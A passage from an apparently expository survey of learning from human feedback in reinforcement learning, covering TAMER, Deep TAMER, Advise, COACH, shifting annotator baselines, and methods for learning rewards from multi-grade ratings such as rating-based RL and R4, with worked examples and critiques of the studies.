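The Tetris agents took less than one action a second, so a press clearly referred to the latest piece. Knox and Stone also tested Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to respond to each action.

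TAMER treats the delay between an action and the trainer's response as random. It assumes that each key press refers to one recent action and gives each candidate a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. Actions less than 0.2 seconds old get no credit because people can't react that fast. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread the credit evenly over delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. With 19 trainers, the agents collected more total reward over 20 attempts than two tuned versions of Sarsa(λ), though the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the stronger version.

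Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that takes the game screen as input. They also changed the loss. If an action ran from time $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the press $h$ came at time $t_f$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2, \qquad w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\, dt$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the press was a response to this action, given an assumed distribution of delays $f_{\text{delay}}$. Warnell and colleagues used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds, a span of 3.8 seconds. An action that began 2 seconds before the press and ended 1.5 seconds before it gets a weight of $0.5/3.8 \approx 0.13$. An action that ended 5 seconds before the press gets a weight of zero.

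TAMER adjusts the model until the weighted sum of its predictions for the recent actions matches the press, so a high prediction for one action can make up for a low prediction for another. Deep TAMER's loss instead pulls the prediction for each recent action towards the press separately. At 20 frames a second, one press of plus labels about 76 frames as good, each with a weight of about 0.013. Many of those labels are wrong, and the method depends on the errors averaging out over many presses.

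### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling, the game that FRESH later used. Nine people each played two games themselves, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. A session typically produced about 1,000 feedback presses.

A thousand labels are very few for a network that takes two screens containing 51,200 pixel values as input. The researchers therefore trained one part of the network, before any human took part, to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. Only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer's presses. Each new press triggered an immediate update so that the trainer could see its effect. The system also stored every press and trained on the stored presses again every ten steps.

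On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Every agent at least matched the person who trained it, and six of the nine did better. An agent can outplay its trainer because judging a throw is easier than making one. A person who mistimes the spin can still see that the ball missed. Double DQN and A3C, which learn without human help, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Nine more people trained agents with the original TAMER, which also failed. Warnell and colleagues think its linear model was too simple for raw pixels. That is plausible, but the two versions of TAMER also differed in their loss and their reuse of stored presses, and the study did not test these differences separately.

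In a test of the delay distribution, eight people trained agents with a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds and then falls quickly. These agents scored lower than those trained with the uniform distribution because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before giving feedback, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result. The uniform distribution puts about 53% of its weight on delays of that length. The gamma distribution puts less than 1% there, so nearly all the credit went to frames in which the ball was already rolling.

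Reaction time is therefore only part of the delay. The designers also need to know when the outcome becomes visible, which varies between tasks and may vary within a single task.

A wide window can give credit to the wrong action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used Deep TAMER to train an agent to patrol the edge of a room in the game Minecraft, with a window from 0.2 to 2 seconds. The windows of successive presses overlapped, so credit meant for a left turn also reached a right turn and vice versa, and the agent sometimes turned back and forth between the two. Two of the researchers did all the training, and the study compared few runs, but this spread of credit follows directly from the loss.

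### Cutting a run into good and bad parts

The delay problem disappears if people mark the stretch of behaviour they are judging. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum designed a system in which a robot proposes a path and the user cuts it wherever the behaviour changes from good to bad or from bad to good. The user then labels each part, and that label applies to every step in the part. In their tests, a path of eight steps needed two cuts on average and yielded eight labels.

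The system uses these labels to work out which reward function the user has in mind. For a candidate reward function $R$, let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Cui and Niekum then assume

$$P(\text{good} \mid s, a, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q_R(s,b)}}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s, a, R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid s, a, R)$$

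where $\alpha$ expresses how far the system trusts the labels. Suppose this gives an action a 0.7 chance of a "good" label under one reward function and a 0.2 chance under another. A "good" label then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 3.5. A "bad" label multiplies the odds in favour of the second by $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$. The labels never say what the reward is, but each one makes some candidates less believable.

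The same calculation helps choose the next path. The system draws plausible reward functions from its current beliefs, finds an optimal path for each, and estimates how much the user's likely answers would change those beliefs. It then shows the user the path with the largest expected change. Building a path one informative action at a time would be simpler, but it could produce aimless back-and-forth movement that the user couldn't sensibly judge.

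Cui and Niekum compared their method with an older one that asks the user for the best action in separate, unconnected states. Across 100 random grids, the older method learned more from each round of questions at first, but theirs gradually caught up. When they counted one cut in a path as the same effort as one demonstrated action, their method learned faster, though that count doesn't include the time spent watching the path.

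The larger limitation is that a program that knew the true reward, rather than a person, made every cut. When the researchers added noise to the program's labels at a rate of 40%, lowering $\alpha$ could improve the results, but human mistakes may follow a different pattern. For example, a person who places a cut two steps late mislabels two steps in a row. The formula also takes "good" to mean "the best action available", whereas many people would call a slightly roundabout path good.

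Computing time is a further obstacle. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing one path took an average of 866 seconds on a grid of 64 squares, and few users would wait that long between questions. Their faster alternative starts the path where the robot's current policy risks losing the most reward. It learned less from each question but took only 0.01 seconds.

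### Adding up praise

TAMER does not look ahead. Another approach is to treat each press as a reward and train the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that this often leads to "positive reward cycles", in which the agent repeats a loop that brings more praise than criticism.

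A person's praise can also create a loop of this kind, like the detour in the three-state example. If a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door five steps away and nothing for a step back, walking straight to the door earns 5, while alternating steps forward and back for 100 steps earns 50.

If the trainer gave −1 for each step back, the loop would earn nothing. This is a case of a more general rule. Extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

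$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ measures how promising each state is, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later rewards. Going round a loop then brings no net gain, because the agent pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in. People don't give feedback this evenly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), point out that labels which are rare or sometimes wrong break the condition.

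They saw the consequences in their own tests, which added praise from a simulated teacher to the game's points. In a small version of Frogger, where a frog earns 500 points for crossing a road, praise worth more than one point could make the agent loop endlessly. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away.

TAMER avoids such cycles because it never adds predictions together, but it depends on the trainer to take the future into account. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) simulated a trainer who reported only each step's immediate reward, and TAMER did badly. They cite evidence that people do not usually give feedback this way, but a trainer does so when they praise a robot for picking up speed and have not noticed the wall ahead.

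### Labels as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues proposed a method called Advise that never turns labels into rewards. It reads "right" and "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in its state. Let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right:

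$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If labels are correct 80% of the time ($C = 0.8$) and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.94$. A difference of one gives 0.80, and a difference of three gives 0.98. The probability depends only on this difference for a given $C$, so ten "right" and eight "wrong" labels also give 0.94. If labels are no better than a coin toss ($C = 0.5$), the probability is 0.5 regardless of which labels the trainer gives.

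If only one action per state can be right, each action's probability also depends on the labels on the other actions. It is proportional to $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$, which is $4^{\Delta}$ when $C$ is 0.8. Three actions with net counts $\Delta$ of 2, 0 and −1 get probabilities of about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. FRESH also assumes a single best action.

The agent also learns from the game's points and estimates how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the trainer's labels and rescales the result. For example, if there are two possible actions, and the agent's experience gives one a 0.3 chance of being best while the trainer's labels give it 0.94, the combined probability is about 0.87. As evidence from the game builds up, it can outweigh a few mistaken labels. This method also means nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth.

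Griffith and colleagues tested the idea with a program instead of a human teacher. They measured how much total reward each method gained over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. When the program labeled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that convert labels into numbers gained 0.58 and 0.16. When the program labeled only half the actions, with 80% accuracy, Advise gained more in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

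The designers have to supply $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the labels hardly helped. Assuming perfect accuracy ($C = 1$) sped up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can make the agent settle on a wrong action when labels are scarce. Their formula also treats each label as independent evidence. A trainer who misunderstands a move will mislabel it every time, and after ten such labels Advise would assign near certainty to the wrong judgment.

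The simulated teacher's standard for the right action also never changed. If real trainers raise their standards, early praise stays in the count and can outweigh later criticism. It would take ten "wrong" labels to cancel ten "right" ones from the first few minutes.

### Praise relative to the agent's usual behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but did not test the idea. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each.

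After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50, labeled as punishment, and +50, labeled as praise and treats. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every participant saw the dog take the same safe but roundabout path. The table gives the feedback on the first step of the third run.

| The dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
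|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the safe, roundabout path | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe path | −10.8 | −18 |

The dog took the same step in all three groups, but people who had seen it do worse gave mild praise, while the others criticized the step. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent because the label depends on what the agent usually does as well as on what it has just done.

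They propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is its expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Suppose the path through the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout path 6 and the shortest path 10. The roundabout path then has an advantage of about 6 for a dog that almost always walks through the green, but about −4 for a dog that almost always takes the shortest path. Praise that follows the advantage also fades by itself, because an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

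The experiment supports policy-dependence better than it supports this particular formula. In the "alright" group, the dog did what it had done twice before, so the advantage of its step was zero, but the average feedback was −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback in the "good" group, but the difference between the "good" and "alright" groups was not statistically reliable. Participants seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the instructions. Some may also have grown stricter because the dog ignored their earlier punishments.

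MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, COACH, which trains the policy directly and has no reward model. After feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Praise moves the policy that way and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability gives a rare action a larger update each time, to make up for the fact that it comes up less often.

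If $f$ equals the advantage, the average update is the one that ordinary policy-gradient methods make, so the policy climbs towards a local optimum. The same holds if the trainer adds any amount $b(s)$ that depends only on the state, because that amount cancels out over the available actions:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a)\, b(s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)} = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a) = 0$$

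The probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A trainer can therefore be generous in one state and strict in another without changing the direction of learning on average, as long as they apply the same standard to every action within a state.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer could press a button to give +1, −1 or +4. The program credited each press to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and gave progressively less credit to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the credit halved about every half second. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the praise applied to almost every earlier action in the session.

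TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer caused one failure on purpose. After many quick presses of praise had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, a single press for staying made it drive off. TAMER had learned to expect a large total for staying, so it treated the single press as a much lower score, below the one it had learned for moving forward. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. One expert trainer made these observations, without a numerical comparison, but the forgetting follows from how TAMER uses the feedback values.

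Shah and colleagues later found a gap in COACH's guarantee, because the original algorithm ignores the discount on later rewards. In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now. The second is better whenever a one-step delay reduces a reward to less than 60% of its value, but COACH prefers the first whatever the discount. Their corrected version, E-COACH, gives less weight to later feedback within an episode. They proved that it converges when the feedback is the immediate reward, a correct-or-incorrect label or the advantage. The proofs assume that a trainer sticks to one of these three kinds of feedback, but the dog experiment gives some reason to doubt that trainers do.

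### Labels from different stages of training

COACH can handle a trainer's changing standard because it applies each piece of feedback immediately to the policy the trainer was watching. A reward model is trained on stored labels and then used to train later policies. It is usually trained on all the labels collected so far, and if people judge relative to the agent's current skill, those labels do not share a baseline.

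Suppose behaviour has a true quality from 0 to 10, and people call it good when it beats the agent's current average and bad when it falls below. Early in training the average is 2, so behaviour of quality 4 is labelled good. Later the average is 8, so behaviour of quality 7 is labelled bad. A classifier trained on both sets of labels learns to score the worse behaviour higher, and a policy trained on those scores moves back towards that worse behaviour.

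A behaviour's score also depends on how many of its labels come from each stage. If annotators give a detour 300 "good" labels early and 100 "bad" labels late, the classifier learns a probability of 0.75, but if the numbers are reversed it learns 0.25. Neither probability is a good measure of the detour itself. More labels or more careful annotators would not fix this, since each label may already be the one its annotator would give on reflection.

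Trainers' silence also distorts the data. Arumugam and colleagues developed Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, and recorded when trainers pressed the feedback keys. In a task where the agent had to walk to a gold block, most early feedback was criticism, and trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. By the end of a patrolling task, they had almost stopped giving any. A dataset built from such sessions therefore contains few labels for the correct behaviour the agent eventually learns. If designers record silence as zero, that behaviour can score lower than a clumsy early attempt that was praised.

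To save human effort, Deep COACH stores stretches of behaviour with their labels and trains on them repeatedly, which brings back part of the problem. It multiplies each stored action's update by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. This shrinks the effect of old praise for a detour that the agent has since abandoned. If the detour's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.05, the update shrinks to one eighteenth. The correction accounts for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but it doesn't change the label, so a detour that the agent still takes half the time keeps its early praise even if the trainer would now criticise it.

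It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary reward models. The participants in the dog experiment knew how good the dog was supposed to be and watched it act. Annotators who receive shuffled segments from several policies have less sense of what is usual, although they may still compare each segment with the last few they saw. The question they are asked also matters, because "Is the mug on the coaster?" has the same answer at every stage of training, while the answer to "Was that good?" can depend on what the annotator compares the behavior with.

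Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods whose reward changes during training and concludes that feedback relative to current skill is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. The review extends the point to signals that involve no human, such as novelty bonuses, which also shrink as the agent learns. It leaves open whether treating such signals as rewards makes training unstable. It also notes that in RLHF, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback keeps it accurate for the current policy but changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize.

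Designers could check for a shifting baseline with little extra labelling by mixing a few early segments into each later round. If the same annotators now call "bad" what they once called "good", designers would need to use separate baselines for the early and late labels before training a reward model on both.

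## Labels with more than two grades

With a middle grade such as "neutral", annotators less often have to force a middling response into "good" or "bad", but they must decide where two boundaries lie instead of one. The designers also have to work out how much better "good" is than "neutral".

### What another grade adds

A forced choice between "good" and "bad" hides differences in quality between segments that get the same label. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, segments of quality 0.05 and 0.45 are both labeled "bad". Segments of quality 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels even from a perfectly careful annotator, though they are almost equally good.

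A binary label carries at most one bit of information, and a five-grade label carries at most 2.32 bits. Five-grade labels reach that maximum only if annotators use all five grades equally often, which is unlikely early in training, when most of what the agent does is bad. If 90% of segments get the lowest grade and the rest are split equally among the other four grades, each label carries 0.67 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for a binary label with the same 90% marked "bad".

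Extra grades also produce more wrong labels. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the annotator's error is equally likely to be anything from -0.1 to 0.1. With one boundary between grades, the annotator mislabels 5% of segments, and each further boundary adds another 5%. But each mistake is smaller, because neighbouring grades are closer together.

| Grades | Wrong labels | Size of one slip on a 0-to-1 scale | Mean squared slip |
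|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 35% | 0.14 | 0.007 |

The average slip is 0.05 in every row, and the average squared slip falls as grades are added. By this calculation, the only drawback of extra grades is the annotator's time. But the calculation assumes that the annotator's impression is equally precise whatever the number of grades, and that the boundaries never move. An annotator who has to remember where "fairly good" ends and "good" begins may place that boundary differently later in the day. If seven boundaries make each judgement twice as rough as one boundary does, the average slip roughly doubles.

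### Giving each grade a number

The simplest way to use several grades is to assign each one a number and train a network to predict it. Huang and colleagues did this in GAIRL, a method that combines demonstrations with live labels. The trainer's label on an action becomes

$$R_h = \begin{cases} +N & \text{the agent reaches the goal} \\ +1 & \text{good action} \\ -1 & \text{bad action} \\ -N & \text{the agent fails} \end{cases}$$

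The researchers set $N$ separately for each task, from 2 for balancing a pole on a cart to 6 for driving a car up a hill. A network $H(s,a)$ learns by regression to predict the average label.

The value of $N$ can determine whether a risky action counts as good or bad. Suppose an action earns "good" ($+1$) nine times out of ten and "failed" ($-N$) once. With $N = 5$, its average is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so the agent gains by taking it. With $N = 10$, the average is $-0.1$, so the agent does better to avoid it, although the trainer's labels are the same.

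GAIRL adds this prediction to a score from a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{demo}}(s,a) + \alpha H(s,a)$$

It also gives every demonstrated action a label of +1, which saves the trainer some work. $\alpha$ stays small while the classifier is still learning. Afterwards, the agent trains on both parts with a larger $\alpha$, which Huang and colleagues tuned for each task.

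In tests on six simulated control tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, GAIRL reached optimal or nearly optimal performance on every task, even when the demonstrations were mediocre. Standard imitation learning did about as well as the demonstrator or worse. Agents that learned from the labels alone did well at balancing the pole and driving up the hill, but did far worse than the demonstrations on the two hardest tasks, controlling a hopping robot and a running one. On those two tasks, raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 also made GAIRL perform worse.

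The labels therefore added something that the demonstrations lacked, but the experiment does not show that four values work better than two, because Huang and colleagues did not run a version with only "good" and "bad". The first authors gave all the feedback, and each task had only three random seeds. The four values also measure two different things, since "good" and "bad" rate an action while "goal" and "failed" mark how an attempt ended.

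### Estimating where each grade begins

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a number for each grade. Their reward model gives every step a reward, and the sum over a segment is the segment's predicted return. They rescale these returns so that the lowest in the labelled data is 0 and the highest is 1. Each grade then covers a range of the rescaled return $\tilde R$, with grade $i$ running from boundary $B_i$ to boundary $B_{i+1}$. The model's probability that the annotator gives grade $i$ is

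$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative when the return lies between the grade's two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them, so the grade whose range contains the return gets the highest probability. Take three grades with boundaries at 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, a segment whose return is 0.5, and $k = 30$:

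| Grade | Range | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | $-30 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = -1.5$ | 0.11 |
| Neutral | 0.4 to 0.7 | $-30 \times 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.6$ | 0.87 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | $-30 \times (-0.2) \times (-0.5) = -3$ | 0.02 |

The designers choose $k$ based on how noisy they think the labels are. At $k = 0$ every grade is equally likely, and at $k = 100$ the probability of "neutral" in this example exceeds 0.99. A segment exactly on the boundary between two grades is equally likely to get either one.

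Training again minimises the cross-entropy loss, adjusting the step rewards to reduce the total over all labelled segments. In this example, the loss is 0.14 if the annotator chose "neutral", 2.24 for "bad" and 3.74 for "good". Once the reward model is trained, the policy trains on the step rewards and the boundaries are no longer needed.

The program sets the boundaries between grades according to how often the annotator used each grade. Suppose someone rates ten segments and calls five "bad", three "neutral" and two "good". The program sorts the ten predicted returns from lowest to highest and places the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. If a stricter annotator called eight of the same segments "bad", the first boundary would lie between the eighth and ninth. Two people can therefore use "good" differently without distorting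 the reward, provided each has their own model. If designers pool the labels, the boundaries reflect the combined proportions and fit neither person.

The proportions also depend on what the annotator sees. A batch from a poor early policy gets many "bad" labels even from a generous annotator. White and colleagues warn that label counts can become very uneven and harm the reward model. They add that people may grade less consistently as they tire.

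The formula also has a weakness within each grade. In the example, the loss for a segment labelled "neutral" is lowest when its return is about 0.54, near the middle of the range. Training therefore pushes the predicted return up for a segment that deserves 0.42 and down for one that deserves 0.68. This tends to erase differences that the annotator could see but had no way to record.

### A user study with twenty people

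White and colleagues recruited 20 people to teach simulated bodies to move. Seven taught a two-legged "cheetah" to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, with a ten-minute break between the two. Every clip lasted one or two seconds. The agents trained during each session and kept training after the person left.

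Despite the method's name, the study used only two grades, "good" and "bad". It tested these labels against comparisons, so its results don't show whether a third or fourth grade helps.

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. For the cheetah it took more than twice as long, which White and colleagues attribute to pairs that looked very similar. Each comparison shows two clips, however, so participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

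For the swimmer, the agents trained on ratings did better on average. For the cheetah, the two methods did about equally well, partly because one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final score below −10, while most other agents finished above 20. White and colleagues also report the average for the best three participants on each task, which was higher for ratings. Picking the best three afterwards excludes the people who found rating difficult, so this is weak evidence about how well the method works for ordinary users. Both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers judged the one from ratings closer to what they had in mind.

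In the questionnaires, participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and they felt more successful when rating. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The study suggests that, for short clips of simple movements, novices can give binary labels faster than comparisons and get a policy at least about as good from the same amount of time. With six or seven people per task, it can't show much more than that. Clips of a second or two also suit single labels, since there is little to remember.

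### Combining two losses

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that people both sort behaviour into categories and judge how far it lies from a standard. Their method therefore trains one reward model on two tasks at once. The first is the classification above, and the second is a regression whose target is

$$R_{\text{target}} = \log\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\Big)$$

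where $y$ is the segment's grade, counted from 0, and the sum adds it once for every step. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50 steps, grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. About three quarters of the distance lies between the lowest grade and the next. The logarithm keeps large targets from destabilising training, but it also brings back the problem that the boundaries were meant to avoid, because the designers again decide how far apart the grades are.

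The combined loss is

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log \lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log \lambda_2$$

The program learns $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along with the reward model. For a fixed $L_{\text{class}}$, the best $\lambda_1^2$ equals $L_{\text{class}}$, so a task gets more weight the better the model fits it. The logarithms stop the program from shrinking both weights to zero.

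Wu and colleagues justify the regression by saying that cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades and treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each grade, but less true of White and colleagues' formula, which derives every probability from a single return and a set of ordered boundaries. In the worked example, the loss was larger for "good" than for "bad" because the return of 0.5 was further from the "good" range.

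On six simulated tasks, with between two and six grades, the combined method consistently beat the classification loss alone. With a suitable number of grades, it also beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. This second comparison favours the new method, because it was tried with five different numbers of grades on each task and the best number varied. Learned weights beat fixed, equal ones in most set-ups, and the difference was minimal in the few exceptions. A program produced all 2,000 ratings for each set-up from the true reward, so the experiments contain none of the human imprecision that the method is supposed to capture.

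A related method, from *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), uses the grades to train the policy as well as the reward model. It adds a term to the policy's training that is meant to push the policy away from all behaviour below the top grade, and most strongly from behaviour with the lowest grade. Their example is a tennis player, for whom missing the ball completely is a worse mistake than hitting it out of bounds.

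### Using only the order of the grades

The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, called R4, needs neither boundaries nor a number for the quality of each grade. At each training step it does the following:

1. It picks one segment at random from each grade.
2. It computes the reward model's predicted return for each segment.
3. It ranks the segments by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
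4. It takes the average squared difference between each segment's rank and its grade.

Suppose three segments have grades 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $\frac{1}{3}(1 + 0 + 1) \approx 0.67$, and it falls to zero if the model swaps the ranks of the first and third segments. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses a smoothed ranking that changes gradually with the returns.

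Two segments with the same grade never appear in the same ranking, so the loss does not push their scores closer together. R4 also works if an annotator adds a grade halfway through, since it uses only the order of the grades.

The R4 paper proves that, under strong assumptions, the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that place every higher-graded segment above every lower-graded one. The annotator must grade without error according to a fixed hidden reward function, the reward model must be able to represent that function, and each grade must cover its own range of returns. The annotator's reward function is then always among those with the lowest loss, whereas White and colleagues' loss can exclude it because of the pull within each grade.

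This guarantee covers only the labelled segments. Many reward functions put those segments in the right order but differ on everything else, and the policy will try behaviour that the data doesn't cover. In one of the paper's simulations, a model trained on comparisons ranked a running robot's attempts much closer to the true reward's order than R4's model did (an agreement of 0.88 against 0.60, where 1 is perfect). Yet the policy trained with R4 scored 748, compared with 464 for the one trained on comparisons.

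The guarantee can hold despite labelling errors. With noisy labels, the squared error is lowest when a segment's rank matches its average grade, so the order stays correct as long as better segments still get higher grades on average. Random errors up and down largely cancel. In a balancing task, the researchers moved a random share of segments up or down by one grade, and R4 with 80% of the labels moved did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% moved. Random errors are the easiest kind for R4, however. An annotator who consistently overrates fast, jerky movement would shift the averages, and R4 would learn that mistake.

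Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, of a hopping robot, or of both. They could use any number of grades from two up, and could skip clips. If a clip was worse than any they had already graded, they could add a lower grade, such as −1. This helps when standards shift during a session, because annotators can extend the scale without invalidating their earlier labels.

The researchers trained both methods on the same 100 ratings from each person. For the arm, R4's policies had an average return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for White and colleagues' method (higher is better). For the hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724. Participants rated the workload at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three did not get that survey. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or AI, so other people might find the task harder. The study supports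 R4 as a way to use ratings, but it does not show that ratings are better feedback than comparisons, because no participant gave comparisons.

### How many grades to offer

In the most direct test, by White and colleagues, one of the researchers trained the simulated cheetah with every number of grades from two to eight, three times each. Three to seven grades produced better policies than two or eight. The researchers explain this by saying that people can attach a clear meaning to a handful of grades but struggle to say how the sixth of eight differs from the seventh.

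The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. A single expert gave all the labels, and with only three runs per setting, chance could have strongly affected the results. Simulations also suggest another cause. When a program assigned the grades without error, more grades helped a walking robot, for which five or six grades worked better than comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. Human confusion can't explain that decline. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the boundaries between grades, which they had spaced evenly over the whole range of possible rewards. An unskilled robot earns rewards only at the bottom of that range, so most of the grades may have gone unused.

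The R4 experiments also suggest that the best range of three to seven grades may be due at least partly to White and colleagues' loss function rather than to human judgement. In simulation, changing the number of grades for the robot arm considerably altered the results of their method but barely affected those of R4.

The placement of the boundaries between grades also matters. R4's simulated teacher began a walking task with 16 grades, half of them for returns below 100 out of 1,000, because an untrained robot rarely scores higher. After the first 40 labels, it switched to 10 grades and merged several of the lowest. A person watching two falls may not be able to tell a return of 15 from one of 25, although a program can.

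R4's participants, who could choose how many grades to use, used between 4 and 12, with an average slightly above six. By comparison, HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, uses five. Some participants used a grade for only one clip, which suggests that they wanted finer distinctions than the clips required. These choices indicate what feels natural to people, but the study did not compare the policies that would result if the same person used different numbers of grades.

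A theoretical result seems to favour fewer options. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study people who compare two items and answer "strongly A", "somewhat A", "somewhat B" or "strongly B". They prove that, with enough answers, a program that adds up the answers recovers the correct order more reliably if it first discards the strengths and keeps only A or B. The result concerns pairs, so it doesn't apply directly to grades for single segments.

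In their model, the answer $k$ is positive if the person prefers A, and its size gives the strength. With $\gamma$ as the true difference between the items,

$$P(k) \propto e^{\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)} \cdot e^{\psi(k)}$$

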